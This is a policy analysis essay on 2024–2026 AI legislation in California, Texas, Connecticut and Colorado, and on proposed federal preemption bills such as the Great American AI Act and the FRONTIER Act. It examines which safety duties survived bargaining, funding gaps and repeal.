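California has taken one AI developer, OpenAI, to court. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and subpoenaed the company in late September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). He sued on 15 November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

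California's lawsuit against OpenAI isn't clear evidence that SB 53 works, because the state could probably have brought much of the case without it. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state calls OpenAI a public nuisance. That legal claim is far older than any AI law. The state also alleges deceptive statements about safety. SB 53 prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, but California's consumer law already prohibited deceptive business practices in general.

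### The return of the vetoed duties

The attacks of 2026 changed the politics of the law. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to amend SB 53 to expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system for certifying independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. He then issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which tells state agencies to develop new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed.

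His office announced the resulting report in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report recommends much of what SB 53 left out. The state would set minimum safety standards itself. Developers would need independent testing during training, development and release, and a verified way to shut their models down. The report also goes beyond SB 1047 by proposing to let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

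These are still proposals, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and a new governor will decide what happens to them. Congress could also override such state rules, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

The same report recommends reviving CalCompute for a different purpose, as a publicly owned cluster on which independent researchers could test advanced models and look for security risks. The state would fund it by adding a surcharge to the fees developers pay the new verification organisations. CalCompute would then no longer depend entirely on the yearly budget, but the surcharge would raise little unless the legislature also made the independent testing compulsory.

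## AI laws in Texas, Connecticut and Colorado

California's bills dealt with catastrophes involving the most advanced models, while legislators in Texas, Connecticut and Colorado started with software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. All three states began with nearly the same duty. A company that built or used such a "high-risk" system would have to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment based on race, sex, age or another protected trait. The similarity was probably not a coincidence, since MultiState's *Texas Proposal Targets AI Developers, Deployers, and Distributors* describes a bipartisan group of 200 state lawmakers who were developing model legislation of this kind.

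Texas and Connecticut combined the duty with support for the AI industry, while Colorado offered companies little in return. None of the three states has the duty today.

### Texas: from reasonable care to intent

Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican member of the Texas House, filed HB 1709 in December 2024. Texas Scorecard's *Texas Lawmaker Proposes Measure to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Development* quotes him as wanting to balance innovation with the public interest and give other states a blueprint. *H.B. No. 1709* included both workforce grants to help Texas keep "a competitive edge" in AI and a regulatory sandbox with exemptions from some rules.

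Capriglione had already narrowed the bill before filing it. An earlier draft, the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, treated a system as high-risk if it was a contributing factor in an important decision. The filed version, HB 1709, treated a system as high-risk only if it counted for more than any other factor.

HB 1709 never passed, but Capriglione filed a second bill, HB 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025. The table compares HB 1709 with the enacted law, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*.

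| Provision | HB 1709, 2024 | HB 149, enacted 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developers, distributors and deployers (companies that use a system) | None | Dropped |
| Risk policies and yearly impact assessments | Required for high-risk systems | None | Dropped |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Companies whose high-risk systems interact with consumers | Government agencies and health-care providers | Narrowed |
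| Explanation and appeal of a harmful decision | Required | None | Dropped |
| Social scoring | Banned for everyone | Banned for government | Narrowed |
| Illegal sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse images | Ban on systems capable of producing them | Ban on systems made solely for this purpose | Narrowed |
| Time to fix a violation before a lawsuit | 30 days | 60 days | Weakened |
| Sandbox | Tests of up to 36 months | Tests of up to 36 months | Kept |
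| AI council | Ten members, with power to make rules | Seven members, with no power to make binding rules | Weakened |
| Workforce grants | Included | None | Dropped |

HB 149 bans companies from developing or using AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate". Suppose a large landlord's software for scoring rental applications rejects Black applicants more often than equally qualified white ones, though nobody intended this. Under HB 1709, the landlord would have had to check for this risk every year and notify the state and the applicants if it found discrimination. Under HB 149, the state must show that the landlord meant to discriminate, and unequal results aren't enough by themselves. The ban also covers only discrimination that other laws already prohibit, so it mainly adds a new penalty. Federal fair-housing law may still give the applicants a claim.

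A reasonable argument for the intent standard is that unequal results can have lawful causes, and a company can't foresee all of them. But the standard gives a company little reason to look for problems it doesn't know about. HB 149 partly makes up for this by protecting companies that discover a violation through their own testing. It also protects those that find one through an internal review while following NIST's supplement on generative AI or a similar framework.

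The broad duties disappeared before any vote on HB 149. In Capriglione's *H.B. No. 149* as introduced, the section that had contained the developers' duties in HB 1709 was already an exception for the sandbox. The enacted law still contains traces of the older bill, such as a presumption that a company used "reasonable care as required under this chapter", although nothing in the chapter now requires such care.

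The House passed the bill by 146 votes to 3 and the Senate by 31 to 0. Those margins are weak evidence of the sandbox's appeal, because by then few companies had much to fear from the rest of the bill.

### A sandbox without its council

The Texas bans have applied since 1 January 2026 and needed no further rule, but the state's own duties depend on funding. Jerry McGinty, director of the Legislative Budget Board, estimated their cost at $24.9 million through August 2027 in *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025). The estimate included 12 new staff for the attorney general and eight for the Department of Information Resources, which runs the sandbox. HB 149 appropriates no money, and it excuses state agencies from any duty it gives them in a year when the legislature hasn't specifically funded that duty.

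California attached a similar condition only to CalCompute, while the Texas condition also covers the web page where consumers can report violations to the attorney general. HB 149 lets the attorney general demand information from a company after receiving a complaint through that page. The page was due by 1 September 2026, eight months after the bans began.

The law's growth provisions have also made slow progress. A company in the sandbox can test an AI system without the usual state licence, though it must still obey the bans. The department must consult the new AI council when it creates the sandbox. In the summer of 2026, the department's director said that appointments to the council were still pending, according to GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies*. The sandbox in that headline is a separate one for government agencies, which the legislature created in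 another law. Abbott had appointed eight people to a different board months earlier, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Appoints Eight To Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Systems Advisory Board* (2025).

Even the narrow bans may not be secure. Abbott said in his signing message, published with the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), that he would tell agencies to protect the state's federal funding if federal law barred states from enforcing AI rules.

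### Connecticut: three sessions

State senator James Maroney, a Democrat, led Connecticut's effort to pass an AI law. His 2024 bill, SB 2, would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care from February 2026, with exceptions for some small businesses, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Setting the Stage* and Rice's *Connecticut Senate Bill 2 Two-Pager Cheat Sheet* (2024). It didn't become law, and the legislature took up a new SB 2 in 2025.

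The 2025 bill combined many AI safeguards with measures to promote growth. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 2* (2025) lists requirements for reasonable care, impact assessments, labels on AI-generated content and documentation for general-purpose models. Developers would also have had to alert the attorney general if a system discriminated against at least 1,000 people. To promote growth, the state would have run a sandbox, an online AI academy and a computing cluster for medical research, and planned a programme to help universities commercialise their discoveries.

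In May 2025 the Connecticut Senate removed large parts of the bill's safety and competitiveness provisions. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's analysis of the amended bill, the Senate cut the reasonable-care duty, the rules on general-purpose models and the content labels. It also cut the computing cluster, a technology advisory board and the commercialisation programme, although a group of outside experts could still be asked for plans on computing and commercialisation. It replaced the regulatory sandbox with a plan for one.

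Under the amended bill, a company using AI to help decide on a loan, a job or a home would still have had to tell the person beforehand and explain an unfavourable decision. The person could correct wrong data and appeal a decision based on it, with human review where technically feasible.

These cuts didn't satisfy Governor Ned Lamont. CT Mirror (2025) reports that the House didn't take up the bill after he threatened to veto it, saying the bill would damage the state's technology sector. But the budget included $500,000 for the online AI academy, and legislators made it a crime to share deepfake intimate images. Because the academy was funded separately, Maroney couldn't use it to win votes for SB 2's duties on companies.

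In 2026 Lamont worked with Maroney and the attorney general on a new bill, SB 5, and signed it in late May as Public Act 26-15. Lamont said it balanced protecting children, treating workers fairly and promoting innovation. Maroney wanted Connecticut to have the most AI-literate workforce in the country (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections*, 2026).

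Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 requires employers to disclose their use of AI in employment decisions, but only for systems they deploy from October 2027. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, note that employers don't have to assess risks and that the law never mentions "algorithmic discrimination". Employers can't, however, cite their use of an automated tool as a defense against a discrimination claim (Shipman & Goodwin, *AI Bill Passes General Assembly*). A separate 2026 bill proposed yearly independent bias audits (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 435*, 2026), which Public Act 26-15 doesn't require.

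In other areas the new law goes further than SB 2 did. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) requires companies that offer AI companions to detect signs of suicide risk and refer users to help, starting in January 2027. It also protects whistleblowers at companies that train the largest models, though the maximum fine is only $1,000 per violation.

The growth provisions in Connecticut's law are mostly about training. The law directs state agencies to tell residents about the AI academy, and WSHU's *CT passes new AI law adding regulations on chatbots, social media* (2026) reports that it funds AI literacy programmes for small businesses and nonprofits. The law only orders another plan for a sandbox, with recommendations due in January 2028, although Lamont's office said the law "establishes" one. Any sandbox would then need further legislation.

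### Colorado: a law that never took effect

Colorado passed its AI Act, SB 24-205, in May 2024, with the reasonable-care duty and yearly impact assessments to begin in February 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). In his signing statement, he asked legislators to improve the law before it began. He worried about its effect on the state's technology industry and objected that it covered discriminatory results regardless of intent. Texas later narrowed its own bill on the same point.

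Legislators failed to amend the law in the regular session of 2025. In a special session that August, they moved its start date to 30 June 2026 but left the disputed duties unchanged.

By the spring of 2026, the Trump administration opposed state AI laws, and the AI company xAI was challenging Colorado's in court. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that Attorney General Phil Weiser said he wouldn't enforce the original law that summer. On 14 May, less than seven weeks before the original law was due to take effect, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

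Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the rewrite to growing concern about overregulation, and lists the EU's agreement to postpone its high-risk rules as one sign of that concern. The EU agreement can't have been the main cause, because negotiators reached it only a week before Governor Polis signed the bill, and by then a bipartisan Colorado committee had already recommended the changes.

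Colorado's new law drops the reasonable-care duty and the yearly impact assessments. It still requires disclosure and record-keeping, and the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. A bank whose software materially influences its lending decisions will have to disclose this, but it won't have to assess beforehand whether the software discriminates. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the statute as narrower, but with "enhanced consumer rights".

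The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, 11 months after the original duties were first due to begin. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

### The fear of losing business

Opponents in all three states argued that the duties would drive business away. Two weeks after Capriglione filed HB 1709, Bloomberg Government's opinion article *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* (2025) warned of higher compliance costs and stifled growth. Lamont made a similar argument about SB 2. The Connecticut business association CBIA objected even to the milder SB 5, and its *Senate Passes Sweeping AI Mandates* (2026) called the bill's obligations costly. The Senate still passed the bill 32 to 4.

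Nobody could test these forecasts against results because the reasonable-care duty never took effect in any of the three states. Companies might have avoided Colorado in anticipation of its law, but that would be hard to separate from their other reasons for choosing a location. The Texas fiscal note covers HB 149's cost to the state, but not what companies would spend or whether any would leave.

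The claim about compliance costs was the stronger part of the argument. A bank with several high-risk systems would have needed staff or consultants to assess them every year, and it would have had to guess what a court would consider reasonable care. HB 1709 limited this burden by exempting small businesses, allowing one assessment to cover several comparable systems, and accepting a similar assessment done for another state's law.

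The claim that companies would move away was weaker. HB 1709 would have applied to companies that did business in Texas or whose products Texans used, wherever they were based. A developer that moved from Austin to another state would have owed the same duties as long as it kept its Texas customers. The law might still have harmed Texas in other ways, by leading some developers to withhold products from the state or by making local companies slower to adopt AI.

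### Whether bundling protected the duties

Texas and Connecticut dropped the reasonable-care duty from their bundles before enactment, and Colorado, which had no bundle, repealed the duty before it took effect. Colorado's replacement law has the broadest rules on automated decisions of the three states. Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that it applies widely to AI used in consequential decisions, whereas Connecticut's disclosure rule covers employment and the Texas discrimination ban requires intent.

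A likely reason is that Colorado had already enacted duties that would take effect if legislators did nothing, so opponents had to assemble a majority to replace them. In Connecticut, opponents only had to keep SB 2 from a vote in the House. The sandbox and the academy couldn't overcome that advantage, partly because the state could fund the academy separately. Enactment also had a disadvantage for supporters, since it gave xAI a law to challenge in court.

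Connecticut's 2026 law is the best evidence for bundling. Governor Lamont, who had threatened to veto SB 2, helped write the new law, which combined duties on companies with workforce training. But it also replaced SB 2's duty of reasonable care with disclosure requirements and added protections for children, which are popular on their own. Lamont might have signed these provisions without the training programmes.

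Lawmakers in Texas and Connecticut cut some benefits for industry along with protections for the public. Texas dropped the workforce grants as well as the duties on companies, and Connecticut's Senate cut the computing cluster and the reasonable-care duty in the same amendment.

Three states can't establish whether bundling helps or hurts safety provisions. They borrowed from similar drafts and faced the same federal pressure, so they aren't independent tests. They also differ in ways that could matter more than bundling, including which party controls the legislature and how the governor views the technology industry. A better test would compare many state bills that contain the same safety duty, some with growth provisions and some without, including bills that died in committee.

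## Safety rules in exchange for overriding state laws

Congress could override many state AI laws with a single federal law, which is called preemption. The AI industry says it needs one national rule to compete, and some members of Congress now offer preemption in return for federal safety requirements. The result depends on whether the federal law is a floor, which lets states pass stricter rules, or a ceiling, which doesn't.

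### The moratorium of 2025

Congress first tried to override state AI laws without offering safety rules in return. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate Republicans took up the bill under budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority but is limited to provisions affecting federal spending or revenue. A plain ban on state laws didn't qualify, so Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, turned it into a funding condition. States that wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband money would have had to pause their AI laws.

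Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws, including ones protecting children, but Blackburn then withdrew her support. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted for removal after his compromise collapsed. But the bundle was a poor one because it offered states a little money and gave nothing to legislators worried about AI's risks.

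Republican leaders then considered adding the block on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that they gave up that plan too. Senate majority leader John Thune called the measure "controversial".

### The order against state laws

In December 2025, President Trump acted without Congress and issued an executive order seeking a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). An executive order can't cancel a state law, so Trump relied on lawsuits and funding conditions. He told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some of their remaining broadband funding, and agencies had to consider similar conditions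 on other grants.

The order has exemptions for child safety, data-centre infrastructure and states' own purchase and use of AI, but they limit only what the White House could propose to Congress. They don't restrict the lawsuits or the funding threats.

The White House published its proposal in March 2026. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that it would keep general state laws on fraud, consumer protection and children but bar states from regulating AI development, which the proposal calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

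The threats have had no obvious effect on state laws about the most advanced models. New York's governor signed one, the RAISE Act, in the same month as Trump's order. The Illinois legislature passed another, SB 315, in 2026, and California's SB 53 is still in force. Colorado replaced its AI Act while the administration was pressing the states, but its governor had wanted changes since 2024. The order may also have discouraged legislators from introducing bills, which would be hard to detect.

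### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that offered safety duties in exchange for overriding state laws. Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had long wanted more oversight of AI. Bullock (2026) reports in *Congress Should Do Something* that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and that Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do.

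The 269-page draft bundles duties on AI developers with scholarships, prize competitions, a permanent research-computing service and a study of liquid cooling for data centres, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. Obernolte said the draft would help ensure that the United States "continues to lead the world in AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

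The draft puts its main duties on the largest developers, using the same thresholds for revenue and computing power as SB 53. They would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. They would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by the government, to check whether the framework is good enough and whether they follow it.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the test for "good enough" is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is weak for the most valuable models, because a developer that expects its model to cure diseases and add trillions of dollars to the economy could argue that a considerable chance of disaster is acceptable.

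The draft would also establish CAISI, NIST's AI testing center, in law and have it license the auditors. CAISI could pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. Trahan's office compares this with a current appropriation of $15 million in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), although the 2026 funding deal specified only up to $10 million. Congress would still have to appropriate the new money, though fees from auditors and large developers could cover part of the cost.

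### Compared with the state laws

Much of the draft comes from state legislation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares it with SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The table also includes the FRONTIER Act, the narrower bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July.

| Provision | California | New York | Illinois | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
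| Who must publish a safety framework | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Same | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Outside audits | None | None | Required; no licensing of auditors | Every six months, by licensed auditors | Yearly; the largest developers also need a licensed assessor |
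| Filings on who owns the developer | None | Required | Required | None | Required |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes | Only for reporting breaches of federal AI law | None |

The June draft has stronger incident-reporting rules than SB 53. Developers would have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt, so the draft would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, which SB 53 did not cover.

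The audits are the biggest addition. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted" standards, but the AI company chooses and pays the auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete for customers by being lenient, with only the distant prospect of a lawsuit to restrain them. Under the federal draft, a lax auditor could lose its licence, but the draft also protects auditors from claims over losses caused by a model they have audited. Without the threat of those lawsuits, only the licensing agency would be left to restrain auditors.

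Bullock also points out that the draft is unclear about what happens when an auditor finds a developer's safeguards inadequate. CAISI could penalise a company for refusing to hire an auditor or withholding records, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's advice. Trahan's office has signalled that it may fix this.

### What the states would give up

For three years, no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate how people use a model after its release, and general laws such as those on civil rights and product liability would still apply. State attorneys general could receive the federal safety reports and sue companies that breached their federal duties.

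Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws that the draft would "federalize" and others as laws that it would preempt. Roll Call notes that the draft itself doesn't distinguish between the two groups. All of these laws would lose their force to the extent that they regulate development, but they differ in whether anything would replace them. California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, would have no equivalent for smaller developers. NIST would write voluntary standards to replace California's watermarking rules.

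The override could reach further than its sponsors intend. Bullock expects courts to ask what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, so California banned the sale of certain meat instead. The Court struck down the ban because its effect was to regulate slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state law requiring chatbots to be safe for children if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock thinks the Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material would almost certainly be overridden, along with parts of Colorado's new law.

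When the three years ended, the federal duties would remain and states could again pass laws on AI development. The existing state laws would probably become enforceable again, since preemption suspends a law without repealing it. Trahan's office says the time limit would force Congress to stay engaged. But Congress could extend the override, and companies would have a strong reason to ask for an extension. By then, states would have lost the chance to respond to three years of progress in AI, which Bullock considers a greater loss than losing the existing laws.

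### From the House to the Senate

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports opposition to the draft from industry, civil society and labour groups. House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes the White House as sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

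Obernolte and Trahan responded in July with the FRONTIER Act, which drops the scholarships, research programmes and CAISI provisions. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and license the assessors. The sponsors seem to have decided that the growth programmes weren't winning enough support to keep. They kept preemption, which suggests that it mattered most to the bargain's supporters.

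The narrowed clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risks, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Child-safety laws and rules on the use of AI would survive. This is close to the one-for-one exchange that Bullock recommends, in which Congress overrides only the kinds of law it replaces. However, the word "new" is confusing because the summary also names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. The summary mentions no three-year limit.

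The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that none of the three state laws includes. A suspension could last 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. The Secretary would have to state the reasons, and the developer could demand a hearing and go to court. This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on those grounds, so the bill would probably stop the government from using export controls as it did against Anthropic in June 2026.

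The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gets weaker over time because it lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. As developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models could fall outside the law. The European Commission, by contrast, can bring smaller models within the AI Act's strictest tier.

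LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as still in committee in September. By then attention had moved to the Senate, where Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own version. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, describes a duty of care that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about who would run the safety tests.

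Revisions dated 19 November would instead preserve state rules that are stronger than the federal ones. That would make the federal duties a minimum and remove much of what the industry hoped to gain.

Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and Republicans will then no longer control both chambers. Supporters of a broad override of state laws therefore have a reason to settle quickly, while Democrats who want a federal floor may expect better terms if they wait. Either side would still need votes from the other to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto any bill that passes.

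### One rule or a floor

The best argument for a single national rule is that developers train a model once and offer it everywhere. They can't easily train separate versions for California and Texas, so the strictest state may set the rule for the whole country, including people who never voted for its legislators. Federal agencies also have more expertise than states do, and better access to classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. Bullock argues that the government needs to start building this capacity now because it can't do so in the middle of a crisis.

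The claim that companies already face an unworkable patchwork of state laws is less convincing for frontier safety. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes state bills as converging on the same basic requirement to publish a safety framework. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours has met the deadline in all three states. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that most companies that use AI would have no obligations under the June draft's frontier rules. Overriding the three laws would save the largest developers some paperwork, but they would probably benefit more from protection against stricter future laws.

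Supporters of a floor expect those future laws to be necessary. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor into a "federal ceiling". States have acted while Congress stalled, and a ceiling would leave the public dependent on Congress to update its own rules. Less than a year after SB 53 took effect, California officials have proposed stronger duties than the law requires.

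Companies have little reason to accept a deal that sets only a federal floor. If states can add whatever rules they like, companies get a new federal regulator without the uniformity they wanted. One-for-one preemption, in which each federal duty replaces only the matching state duty, is a reasonable compromise if the federal duties are at least as strong as the state ones and begin on time.

### A gap between two laws

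The timing matters because the federal duties would begin on different dates. Suppose Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in its July form on 1 March 2027 and its override of SB 53 began that day.

| Duty | Under SB 53 | Under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report when releasing a model | In force | From 1 March 2027 |
| Report serious incidents to the government | In force | Once the Under Secretary sets up a reporting channel, due by 28 August 2027 |
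| Report risks from internal use of models | In force | Once a similar channel exists, also due by 28 August 2027 |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | In force | By 1 March 2028 |
| Yearly compliance audit | None | First audit by 1 March 2028 |
| Assessment by a licensed organisation | None | Within a year of the first licence |

Suppose a developer loses control of a model in April 2027 and someone is injured. Under SB 53, the developer would have had to tell California within 15 days. Under the federal law, it would have to report within 72 hours, but through a channel that might not exist until August. If people were still in imminent danger, the developer would have to tell a law-enforcement agency within 24 hours, which it could do without a new channel. The Commerce Department could issue an emergency order, but only if it found out about the danger.

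General law would also protect the public. An injured person could sue, and California could bring claims like those in its case against OpenAI. But these remedies mostly come after the harm, and they wouldn't reveal a near miss. For up to a year, a developer could also weaken its safety framework or stop following it without breaking either law, as long as it didn't mislead anyone.

A shortage of money or staff could make the gap longer. The bill lets the Under Secretary charge developers the cost of registering them, but those fees don't cover the reporting channels or the rules. The bill also sets no penalty for missing the 180-day deadline, and NSF is more than two years late with an ethics instruction that Congress ordered on similar terms. The framework duty is safer from delay, because its main contents are in the bill and it would begin after a year even if the Under Secretary had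 written nothing.

The requirement for licensed assessments is the least certain to take effect. In the June draft, developers had to hire a licensed auditor within a year of enactment. In the July bill, the period starts only when the Under Secretary issues the first licence to an organisation able to take on the work. The change is fair to developers, who can't hire an assessor before one is licensed, but the bill sets no deadline for issuing that licence, so the duty might never begin.

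## What the lasting provisions have in common

Congress hasn't passed any of the federal bills on frontier AI, so nobody can yet tell how their safety duties would fare. The table covers safety provisions that governments adopted, plus one duty that two states dropped before enactment. It applies the five tests of survival: strength, money, implementation, timing and enforcement. "Not needed" means the provision could start without new money or further rules. A question mark means the answer is unknown, and a dash means the question never arose.

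| Provision | Kept its proposed strength? | Funded? | Rules or forms issued? | Applied on time? | In force and enforced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF ethics instruction | ? | Not needed | No | No | In the statute, but not carried out |
| NSF rule on foreign talent programmes | ? | Not needed | Mostly | Yes | In force; enforcement ? |
| Ban on chip expansion in China | ? | Not needed | Yes | Yes | In force; enforcement ? |
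| Intel's statutory worker commitments | ? | Yes, but Intel may now spend the money on factories | Yes | Yes | May have expired |
| Intel's extra workforce policies | ? | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Removed in 2025 |
| NIST's AI risk framework | ? | Partly | Yes | 25 days late | Current but voluntary; revision under way |
| NIST's AI testing center | ? | Partly | Yes | No date set | Tests continue; public reports stopped |
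| EU duties on general-purpose models | Stronger than the Commission's text, weaker than Parliament's | Partly | Yes | Yes | In force; information requests sent |
| EU duties on high-risk systems | Narrower than the Commission's text | ? | One standard accepted | No, 12 to 16 months late | Not yet |
| EU limits on live biometric identification | Stronger than the Commission's text, weaker than Parliament's | ? | ? | Yes | In force; enforcement ? |
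| Biden's reporting duty for large models | ? | ? | No final rule | Partly | Revoked in 2025 |
| Safeguards for federal agencies' AI | ? | ? | Yes | Deadline reset, 16 months later | In force in weaker form; compliance ? |
| Security conditions on federal land | ? | Not needed | No lease signed | No | Revoked in 2025 |
| Trump's review of AI cyber risks | Weaker than the May 2026 draft | ? | Yes, but unpublished | Yes | Voluntary; participation ? |
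| California's SB 53 duties | Weaker than the July 2025 text | Not needed | Mostly not needed | Yes | In force; enforcement ? |
| Texas ban on intentional discrimination | Weaker than HB 1709 | Not needed | Not needed | Yes | In force; enforcement ? |
| Colorado's reasonable-care duty | ? | Not needed | Not needed | No | Repealed before it took effect |
| Reasonable-care duty in Texas and Connecticut | Dropped | – | – | – | – |

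Evidence is scarcest on enforcement. For most of the provisions still in force, outsiders can't tell whether anyone checks compliance, so "lasting" often means only that a provision is still law.

### Five kinds of loss

Bargaining before enactment weakened the state bills the most. If lawmakers drop a duty at this stage, no one can enforce it or defend it in court, and its supporters need a new majority to restore it.

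A lack of funding mainly stops things that the government has to build or staff, such as the Texas web page for complaints about AI. A clearer example is the National Health Workforce Commission, which Congress created in the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010. Congress declined to fund the Commission, according to the legal scholar Gabriel Scheffler (2024), so no federal body coordinates the response to problems such as a shortage of primary-care doctors.

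Agency inaction is hard to notice because it requires no vote or announcement. The agency can always say that it still intends to comply, as NSF could about its ethics instruction.

Postponement keeps the duty in the law, but it gives opponents more time. Colorado's legislators delayed a duty and then repealed it. Delay can also discourage companies from preparing. People won't invest in complying with a law they expect legislators to rescind or revise, according to a summary of a research project on the durability of laws on Grantome, a database of research grants. Companies that hold back for this reason will be unready on the new date and can then ask for more time. The EU's high-risk rules could face this problem in 2027.

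Repealing or renegotiating a provision requires a formal act, but the number of people who must agree varies greatly. A president can revoke an executive order alone. The Commerce Department needed only Intel's consent to change Intel's contract, while Colorado needed a vote of its legislature to change its law.

One provision can suffer several of these losses. The EU's high-risk rules, for example, went through bargaining, late standards and postponement.

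### Legal form and money

Intel's contract is the best evidence that a statute makes a provision harder to remove. The company and the Commerce Department agreed to drop everything the law allowed them to drop, and most of what remained was required by statute. But a statute doesn't ensure that an agency carries out a duty. NSF met the deadline for its foreign-talent rule and missed the one for its ethics duty, although both were in the same Act. A statute also doesn't prevent a later repeal. Colorado legislators repealed a statutory duty that had a fixed date and needed no further rules.

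Some provisions have lasted without a statute, including NIST's AI testing and the chief AI officers in federal agencies. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, notes that later administrations can easily change an executive order. Even so, presidents have formally revoked only about a quarter of the orders issued between 1937 and January 2021. They revoked 21% of the orders that moved, released or set aside government property or staff, compared with 30% of the others. A president can't easily recover land that a predecessor has sold, but a requirement to keep reporting on AI models has little lasting effect once a president ends it.

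Funding does little to explain which duties on companies and grant applicants lasted, because most could start without an appropriation. It matters more when the provision is a programme, but it doesn't guarantee that the programme will last. Congress required and funded the National Semiconductor Technology Center, and the Commerce Department still cancelled the award to run it.

### Who defends a safety duty

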